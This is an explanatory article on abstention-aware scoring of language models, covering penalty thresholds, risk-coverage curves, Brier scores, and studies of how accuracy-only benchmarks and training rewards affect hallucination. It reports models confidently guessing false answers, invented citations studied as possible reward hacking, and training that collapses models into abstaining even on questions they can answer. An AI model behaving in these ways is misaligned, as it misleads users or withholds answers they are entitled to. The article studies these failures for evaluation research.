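# Abstention-aware scoring as a predictor of language model trustworthiness

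## What is abstention-aware scoring, and how does it work?

Abstention-aware scoring is a way of grading the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An ordinary test counts only right answers, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. In abstention-aware scoring, a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer lowers the score, and an abstention, meaning a reply that gives no answer because the model does not know or is unsure, leaves it unchanged. A model that guesses badly can therefore score lower than one that answers no questions.

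Abstention-aware scoring responds to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state plausible falsehoods as confidently as facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that tests which count only right answers help hallucination persist. The idea of penalising errors is much older than language models. Chow (1957), designing a machine to recognise printed characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The arithmetic has stayed simple, but it is much less obvious that a model with a good score will be reliable at work.

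### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

Several later tests use the same three outcomes as SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a second language model grades each reply. The grader marks a reply correct if it contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it, incorrect if anything in it contradicts the reference, and "not attempted" if neither holds. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, because a false claim counts even when it is hedged. A reply that tells the user to look it up online is marked "not attempted".

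That last grade covers more than admissions of ignorance. If the right figure is 120,000, "around 100k" also gets this grade, since it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) assign a single letter to expressions of uncertainty, refusals and replies too vague to make a factual claim. Some tests add another grade, such as "partially correct" in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which covers replies like "25" when the reference is 24.8.

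Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used essentially the same grading instructions on small open models and found that the grades agreed with hand-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample. However, while 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence, another 7.7% were counted as abstentions without doing so. More than a third of the abstentions therefore depended on the grader's interpretation of the content, and a stricter definition would have produced a different abstention rate from the same replies.

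A safety refusal differs from an abstention due to lack of knowledge, even when the wording is identical. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, build pairs of requests to isolate the difference. For example, a model should decline to give an invented person's phone number because no answer exists, and a real private person's number because sharing it would be wrong. The first reason is epistemic and the second is normative. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use "abstention" for both in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field. The narrower, epistemic sense is the useful one here because only an epistemic abstention carries information about what a model knows. Graders that put all non-answers in one category lose this distinction, though a model has little reason to refuse questions about football scorers on grounds of harm.

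### What the scores are supposed to predict

Deployed trustworthiness is how far users can rely on a model's answers on real tasks, with the tools it normally has, such as web search. The most direct measure is the error rate among the answers users receive. A second is how much harm those errors do. Kalai and colleagues, for example, contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false load limit for an elevator. A third is whether users rely on the right answers and distrust the wrong ones, which depends on the users as well as the model, since they may ignore a warning of low confidence.

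Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts an outcome measured outside the test. To test it for abstention-aware scores, someone would have to score a set of models, observe the same models in real use, and check whether the higher scorers also did better on one of these measures. To justify using these scores, they would also have to show that the scores forecast better than plain accuracy does. Jackson and colleagues claim predictive validity when they write that their index aligns with a model's usefulness in real usage, but the formula alone cannot support that claim. Wei and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether a model that gets short factual answers right also writes long replies without errors.

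### When answering pays

Suppose a model has an answer ready, and the chance that the answer is right is *p*. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L*, the error penalty. Answering then has an expected score of

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Abstaining has an expected score of exactly 0. Answering is the better choice when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and so

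*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold, *t*. Read the other way, a test designer who wants answers only above a threshold *t* should set the penalty at *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Kalai and colleagues use four settings:

| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | whenever there is any chance of being right |
| 1 | 50% | when right is likelier than wrong |
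| 3 | 75% | when the odds are better than 3 to 1 |
| 9 | 90% | when the odds are better than 9 to 1 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and a model that wants the best score should never abstain.

The rule goes back to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal way for a recognition system to reject inputs it cannot read safely. In Chow's version, as restated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of *r*, and the answer is correct with probability *p*. The expected loss from answering is then 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when 1 − *p* < *r*, or *p* > 1 − *r*. This is the same as answering when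 *p* exceeds a threshold *t*, with *t* = 1 − *r*.

A test can also give partial credit for abstentions instead of penalizing wrong answers. A correct answer then scores 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. Answering has an expected score of *p* and abstaining always scores *t*, so answering is better when *p* > *t*, as before. Subtracting *t* from all three scores gives 1 − *t*, 0 and −*t*, and dividing those by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −*L*. Shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change any decision or ranking, so the versions below are the same rule in different units.

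| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −*L* |
| Paid abstention | 1 | *t* | 0 |
| Centred version | 1 − *t* | 0 | −*t* |

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use the centred version, which has the simplest expected score for answering, *p* − *t*. Kalai and colleagues prefer paid abstention when they write instructions for a model, because "abstaining earns 75%" translates directly into "answer if you are more than 75% sure". The choice of scale affects how large a result looks. In one of Moon's comparisons at *t* = 90%, the gap between two ways of deciding when to answer was 0.006 on the paid-abstention scale, but about ten times as large (0.063) when the same replies were scored on the penalty scale.

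Abstention-aware scoring only sets an incentive. Chow's character reader was given the statistics of the characters and the noise, but a language model has to estimate *p* itself, and a threshold doesn't help if that estimate is poor. A test with an open rubric states the penalty in the question. A closed rubric leaves it out, so the model has to guess the penalty as well.

### The scores in use

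Most published scores are calculated from the same three counts: *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, out of *N* questions. An invented example shows how widely the scores can differ. Models A, B and C each face the same 100 questions. A answers all of them and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. C gets 10 right and 1 wrong and abstains on 89.

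| Score | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c*/*N* | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Coverage | (*c* + *i*)/*N* | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| Correct given attempted | *c*/(*c* + *i*) | 50% | 80% | 91% |
| F-score | 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *a*) | 50% | 53% | 18% |
| Hallucination rate | *i*/(*i* + *a*) | 100% | 17% | 1% |
| Points at *L* = 0 | *c* | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Points at *L* = 1 | *c* − *i* | 0 | 30 | 9 |
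| Points at *L* = 3 | *c* − 3*i* | −100 | 10 | 7 |
| Points at *L* = 9 | *c* − 9*i* | −400 | −50 | 1 |

A scores highest at *L* = 0, B at 1 and 3, and C at 9, though the models are the same in every row. At *L* = 9, A and B both score below 0, the score for always abstaining.

The reason is clearer if we treat A, B and C as one model with different degrees of caution. The threshold for a single answer also applies to a batch of answers, which raises the score only if its success rate is above the threshold. To turn B into A, the model answers the 50 questions that B skipped and gets 10 right and 40 wrong. That is a success rate of 20%, so the extra answers raise the score only while the threshold is below 20%, or *L* is below 0.25. To turn C into B, the model answers 39 more questions and gets 30 right and 9 wrong. That is a success rate of 77%, so the extra answers raise the score until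 *L* reaches about 3.3. C stays above the baseline until *L* = 10, because 10 of its 11 answers are right.

Points at *L* = 1, divided by the number of questions, are the net score: the share answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. Jackson and colleagues multiply it by 100 and call it the Omniscience Index. The net score is easy to read and easy to misread, because zero has two meanings. A reaches zero by being wrong as often as right, and a model that never answers reaches it too. A user would notice the difference at once. An identity from Terven and colleagues, put into penalty units, separates the two ingredients:

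points per question = coverage × (correct given attempted − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The sign of the net score depends only on whether the model's answers are right more often than the threshold requires, but its size also depends on coverage. One measure of trustworthiness in deployment is the error rate among answers given, which is one minus the accuracy of those answers. Two models with the same net score can therefore have very different error rates.

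Hallucination rate needs the most care of all these terms because papers define it differently. Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including partially correct answers and abstentions. This rate describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer but ignores how often that happens, so a model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%. One of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Kalai and colleagues use the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions. For model B, the three definitions give 17%, 20% and 10%.

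The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted, an average that stays low if either part is low. Wei and colleagues offer it as a single figure for SimpleQA. They note that a model that attempts every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, as does a model that is right on 80% of its attempts but has only 19% accuracy. *Thomson* (2026) reports the F-score on a cleaned-up SimpleQA and remarks that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

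How far from free depends on the model, and this is an odd property. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score always rewards a guess with a better than even chance of success. Their formula implies something stronger. Add one more question to the test. Answering it raises the expected F-score, to a close approximation, whenever *p* exceeds

*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *a* + 1),

which on a long test is about half the F-score the model already has. A model with an F-score of 30% gains by guessing at anything it has more than a 15% chance of getting right. A model at 90% should hold back below 45%. The F-score thus contains a hidden penalty, and the penalty is most lenient towards the models that make the most mistakes. That is one reason Wei and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as the single figure without a loophole, at the price of a somewhat arbitrary choice of its size.

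*A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) describes a similar but older compromise called c@1, a measure from Peñas and Rodrigo that credits each unanswered question at the model's overall accuracy. A scores 50% on this measure, B 60% and C 19%. c@1 doesn't deduct points for a wrong answer, but the model misses the credit it would have earned by abstaining.

### Risk-coverage curves

Any single penalty for errors sets one trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. A risk-coverage curve shows the whole range of trade-offs a system can make. Its axes are coverage, the share of questions the system attempts, and selective risk, the error rate among those attempts. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats the curve as the full performance profile of a system that may abstain.

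Drawing one takes an answer to every question and a confidence figure for every answer. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and lowers the cut-off step by step. At each step the system gives all answers above the cut-off and withholds the rest, and the evaluator plots the error rate against the share given. If A, B and C are the same model, they are three points on one curve:

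| Point | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| C | 11% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| A | 100% | 50% |

At the right-hand end of the curve, the system answers every question, so its error rate there depends only on its accuracy. The rest of the curve depends on how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. If the figures were unrelated to correctness, the curve for the model in the example would be flat at 50% errors for any coverage. The model would make no errors until it had given all 50 of its right answers if the figures ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

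This separates two kinds of change that can look the same in a penalised score. Greater caution moves a model along its curve, with fewer errors and fewer answers, while better judgement moves the curve itself. Terven and colleagues report a change of the second kind. They trained a separate component to decide which answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, to release, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. On trivia questions, with results pooled over two thresholds, coverage was 30.9% with the component and 20.2% with the filter, and the error rate among released answers was 14.5% with the component and 23.0% with the filter. Caution alone could not produce both improvements. But on a second set of questions, the component scored below the always-abstain baseline.

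The curve also lets the user choose a policy without setting a penalty for wrong answers. A hospital may find it hard to say how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one, but easier to say that at most 5% of answers can be wrong, or that the system must handle at least 80% of queries. Franc and colleagues proved that these goals lead to the same policy as Chow's penalty-based rule, which is to rank the questions by expected loss and answer those below a cut-off. Only the position of the cut-off differs, and cases exactly on it may need to be decided at random. A penalty, an error limit and a coverage target are therefore three ways to choose a point on the curve.

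To compare systems, researchers often summarize the curve in a few numbers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area under it, where lower is better, and the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. Franc and colleagues show that the area equals the expected error rate when the required coverage is picked at random, but few deployments pick it that way. The area includes the error rate at 10% coverage, for example, which matters little for a system meant to answer nearly everything. The error rate at a stated coverage is therefore usually closer to what a user would experience.

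### Grading stated probabilities

A plain chatbot reply gives a single point rather than a curve. If the model also states a probability that its answer is right, a test can grade that probability. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really holds. The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the average of (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

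If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states 70% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected score worsens to 0.30 if the model overstates its confidence at 100%, and to 0.25 if it understates it at 50%.

A proper scoring rule is linked to abstention because it averages over many thresholds for acting on an answer. Suppose each user has a threshold *t* and acts on the answer if the stated probability *q* exceeds it, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the centred units above, a user who acts on a wrong answer loses *t*, and a user who passes over a right one forgoes 1 − *t*. If the answer is wrong, every user with a threshold below *q* has acted on it, and the average loss is the integral of *t* from 0 to *q*, which is *q*²/2. If the answer is right, every user with a threshold above *q* has missed it, and the average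 loss is the integral of 1 − *t* from *q* to 1, which is (1 − *q*)²/2. Both are half the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles the losses in its derivation to get the full Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) keeps the half, but the factor has no effect on any ranking.

A test with a single error penalty is the extreme case in which the whole crowd shares one threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classifies this kind of score as proper but not strictly proper. It gives no incentive to misstate a probability, but with a threshold of 75%, it treats 76% and 99% the same, while the Brier score distinguishes them.

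But the Brier score leaves out something that the penalised score includes. A model that is always wrong, and always states a 0% chance of being right, has a perfect Brier score of 0. It forecasts its own failure without fault and is no use to anyone. Kalai and colleagues make the same complaint about calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Penalised scoring credits right answers as well as good decisions about them. The two can be joined: if a model answers whenever its stated probability exceeds the threshold, its centred score, averaged evenly over all thresholds, works out at

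(accuracy − Brier score)/2,

where accuracy is what the model achieves when it answers everything. The model that is always wrong and always says so gets 0, the same as the always-abstain baseline.

The identity also shows why calibration is not enough. Suppose two models each answer half of a test correctly. One assigns 50% confidence to every answer, while the other assigns 100% to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence lets users tell which answers to trust. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 and an averaged score of 0.125, and the second has a Brier score of 0 and an averaged score of 0.25.

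Proper rules don't have to weight all thresholds evenly. The logarithmic score, the other common proper rule, weights each threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), grows without bound near 0 and 1. It therefore penalizes confident errors far more severely than even weighting does, and a wrong answer with a stated probability of 100% receives an infinite penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a family of rules for AI agents that forecast their own success, with two parameters that shift the weight towards low or high thresholds. The choice of proper rule can change how the same forecasters rank, just as the size of the penalty changes the ranking of A, B and C.

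In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds when people know roughly, but not exactly, how harmful an error is. Their case comes from medicine, where critics had objected that the Brier score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would use. The relevant range for a biopsy decision, for example, might run from 5% to 20%. The operator of a language model could average between, say, 75% and 95%. Medical researchers also have a version of the error penalty, called "net benefit". It counts the patients whom a test rightly flags and subtracts the number it wrongly flags multiplied by *t*/(1 − *t*). If right answers replace the first group and wrong answers replace the second, net benefit becomes the penalised score with *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

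## Does grading by accuracy alone reward guessing?

A model that maximises accuracy should never abstain, and Kalai and colleagues use this fact to explain why hallucination has persisted despite many attempts to reduce it. They posted the argument in September 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. The mathematics is hard to dispute, but the causal claim that ranking models by accuracy keeps them guessing is much harder to establish. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, whose models feature in the evidence. The fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, declares no competing interests.

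### Why a guess never scores worse

Under right/wrong grading, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that such an answer always exists, however unsure the model is, provided the question has a right answer. At least one of the finitely many plausible answers is correct, so their chances of being right add up to at least 1 and cannot all be zero. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention earns nothing.

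Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for expressing uncertainty. Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, have no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, which tests models on real software bugs, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a wrong fix. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats out of 10, but the credit it gives is minimal. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

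The review covers ten prominent tests as of mid-2025 and leaves out some that credit uncertainty. For example, HELM, a large collection of evaluations from Stanford, includes a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues chose the ten for their influence, since they are criticizing the scores that developers advertise.

The paper's other main result concerns where the errors come from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of private people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated pretrained model, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. That share estimates how many facts are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to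 Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact bound subtracts correction terms, which come to about two percentage points for birthdays with 100 million training examples. The bound applies to pretrained models that reproduce the statistics of their data, including how often abstentions appear. Later training can bring the error rate below it by teaching the model to abstain more.

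### Two models on the same test

Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. They first gave the questions alone, then added an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. The net scores below are calculated from their figures.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
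|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

When given only the question, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy but 51.4 points lower on net score. The net score is closer to what a user would notice, since 79% of o4-mini's answers were wrong, compared with 57% of GPT-5-mini's. Neither model is reliable on these questions, and a model that answered nothing would have had a higher net score than both.

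When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy as well. It had trailed earlier because it abstained more often, not because it knew less. It attempted an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the answers it had held back would have been correct.

A model's abstention rate can vary between runs, however. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, gives 52% abstentions, 22% correct and 26% wrong for the newer model, and 1%, 24% and 75% for the older one. The ranking is the same on both measures, but the newer model's abstention rate is 11 points lower than in the *Nature* run.

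### What an open rubric changes

Kalai and colleagues propose rewriting existing benchmarks with open rubrics, which tell the model how its answers will be scored. They compare this to an exam, where students know the marking scheme and guess more than they would in everyday life. A model could then guess when accuracy is the goal and abstain when errors are heavily penalized.

To study developers' incentives, they tested whether each kind of scoring would favour adopting a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They ran four leading models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. Each cell shows the score without the check, then with it.

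| Model | Closed rubric, accuracy | Closed rubric, net score | Open rubric, accuracy | Open rubric, net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

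Under the closed rubric, the check lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it removed more wrong answers than right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers, calculated as accuracy minus the net score, fell from about 28% to 9%, while the share of right answers fell by about 10 percentage points. The check therefore improves that model's score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point.

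Under the open rubric, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.71 to 0.73. The instruction at zero penalty was to always guess, which ruled out abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of withholding inconsistent ones. The fall to 0.61 and the rise to 0.73 therefore come from different procedures. The rise shows that a second attempt helps accuracy a little, but not that a developer can add abstentions without losing accuracy.

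The net scores also rose under the closed rubric, so an error penalty is enough to make the check worthwhile even when the model isn't told about it. Stating the penalty also helps because the model can adapt to it. Without the check, Grok 4's net score was 0.02 when the penalty was hidden and 0.22 when it was stated in the question. But the models adapted only partly, since without the check all four scored below the always-abstain baseline at penalties of 3 and 9. Kalai and colleagues also concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, where people rarely state a threshold.

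### Training rewards and abstention

None of this shows that benchmarks made the models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. The OpenAI post concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint, calls the work "entirely theoretical" and attributes the problem to post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In those stages, Vempala says, "I don't know" is penalised as much as an error. It is hard for outsiders to test how scoreboards influence developers, but researchers can test the effect of training rewards by changing the reward and checking whether the model still abstains.

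In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to one question, a program assigns each a reward, and training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a right answer earns +1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. An abstention can then never score above its group's average, so training never makes it more likely. If the other replies are all wrong, every reply gets the same reward and nothing changes. If at least one is right, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. If an abstention earns 0 instead, it becomes more likely when the other replies are all wrong and less likely when they are all right.

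In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with each reward. The table gives average results over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answering without search. The abstention column is the share of questions left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
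| Right/wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward (+1, 0, −1) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Human-preference method (RLHF) | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |

The right/wrong reward eliminated abstention and raised accuracy by 4.6 points and errors by 10.2 points. The three-way reward cut errors by more than 30 points and lowered accuracy by about one point. The accuracy loss was larger for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

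Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, also found that a right/wrong reward drove abstention to zero, but errors did not always increase. On one set of questions, Llama's errors fell from 55.3% to 43.7%, even though it now answered everything, because its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Qwen's errors on the same questions rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. The reward reliably removes abstentions, but its effect on the number of errors depends on how much the model learns.

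Training a model to abstain in one subject can also make it abstain in another. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. This could cut abstention on unanswerable questions by more than 80%. They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% without the change. On factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, abstention rose from 9% to 99%, though all the training was in mathematics. Accuracy on the five ordinary mathematics tests fell by up to seven points. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, abstention on the word problems barely recovered, reaching 4%.

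Terven and colleagues compared a right/wrong reward with one that penalised errors according to a stated threshold, using three models and two sets of questions. The reward with the penalty gave higher scores in all six cases, by between 0.13 and 0.45 points per question in the centred units. But five of those six scores were below what a model would get by always abstaining. Much of the gain came from avoiding bad guesses rather than from giving good answers.

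Together these experiments show that changing the reward can remove or restore abstention in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The size of the effect in commercial models is unknown, because they are much larger and go through a mixture of training stages.

### When the penalty silences the model

An error penalty can also teach a model to abstain on everything. Gao and colleagues often saw this with the three-way reward and call it the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on them makes abstention more likely. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

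Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model that has stopped answering may not start again. Suppose it answers with probability *a*. The training signal that would change *a* contains the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Developers usually add a second signal that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but it contains the same factor, so both signals shrink as the model stops answering. The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average and the model's decisions on different questions are linked, so that learning to abstain on hard questions makes it abstain on easy ones too.

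Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. When forced to reply, it got 94% to 97% of them right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so the training curve appears to show improvement. The three-way reward in TruthRL did not cause a collapse. Che and colleagues attribute this to its mild penalty and probably to an easier mix of training questions.

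Training can also cancel the effect of changing the penalty's size. The three-way reward keeps the threshold at 50% for every question, and *TIAR* (2026) replaces it with a reward that varies. Raising the penalty should also move the threshold, but a common training method divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. If a group has one answer and the rest are abstentions, the size of the penalty then doesn't affect how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Che and colleagues show that in this case a penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 82%, acts like a penalty of 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found that retraining with different abstention rewards barely changed the share of questions a TruthRL model answered.

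Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy alone, with the right/wrong reward, and used a separate confidence estimator to decide which answers to release. At the same coverage, the error rate among released answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and the combination did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but an estimator fitted afterwards could still pick out most of the bad answers. A right/wrong reward thus seems to reduce abstention more than it removes the information needed to abstain well. Che and colleagues' theory leads them to a similar design, in which the model always answers and reports its confidence during training, and the operator applies the threshold only when the model is in use.

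### Human preferences and commercial pressure

Training on human feedback may also reward confidence. Developers train models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the resulting reward models inherit people's preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. If so, changing how benchmarks are scored would solve only part of the problem.

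The direct evidence for this is mixed. In the TruthRL comparison, the human-preference method made Llama less accurate and slightly more error-prone, but Llama also abstained more often, and Qwen's abstention rate hardly changed. By contrast, abstention disappeared under a right/wrong reward. The human-preference method tested is only one version of preference training, though, and a different set of judgements could have a different effect.

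In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied invented references, which look as good as real ones to anyone who does not check them. Across twelve open models at different stages of training, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. A simple preference model that saw only the citations' surface features favoured the post-trained output 86% of the time, because it contained more citations. But the rise was not greatest where invention was most tempting, which Naboulsi had predicted it would be. Models that have learned to follow instructions may instead be supplying citations because someone asks for them. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require changing the reward during training. Naboulsi also notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives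 as causes of hallucination without separating them empirically.

Wei Xing, an assistant professor of mathematics, makes a commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts that the proposed scoring would reduce hallucinations but worries about how users would react if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Xing calls that figure conservative, but it is an extrapolation, because the theorem concerns rare facts in training data, not how often people ask about them. Xing's argument about cost is stronger. The consistency check requires two answers and a judgement instead of a single answer, so it would raise a company's costs even though users would get fewer answers.

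Kalai and colleagues' own example is the strongest evidence against the simple view that accuracy leaderboards make developers release models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains far more than o4-mini and has lower accuracy on SimpleQA, when most headline benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. A developer can evidently accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors. Accuracy rankings make that choice less attractive, but no one has published an experiment that changes a leaderboard's scoring and measures how developers respond.

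## Which benchmarks score this way, and how do current models do?

Few benchmarks both deduct points for wrong answers and have published results for most leading models. AA-Omniscience, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, is one, and models' scores on it have risen steeply since it launched in November 2025. Several other tests record abstentions but penalise errors less, or measure a different kind of abstention.

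### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The test is closed-book, so models answer from memory. Jackson and colleagues argue that memory matters even for models with web search, because a model relies on it to choose what to search for. Their example is a model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" when a user asking about MCP clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software.

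An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then revised or discarded the weak ones. One draft read, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases fit that description, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to Python 3.13's documentation because the question tested knowledge of a web page rather than Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried every question on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard. The scores therefore reflect performance near the limits of the models' knowledge, so a model that gets half of these questions wrong may do far better on everyday ones.

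The questions are all in English, and many of the sources are American or British. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording could favour other models in its family, although GPT-5 scored poorly at launch.

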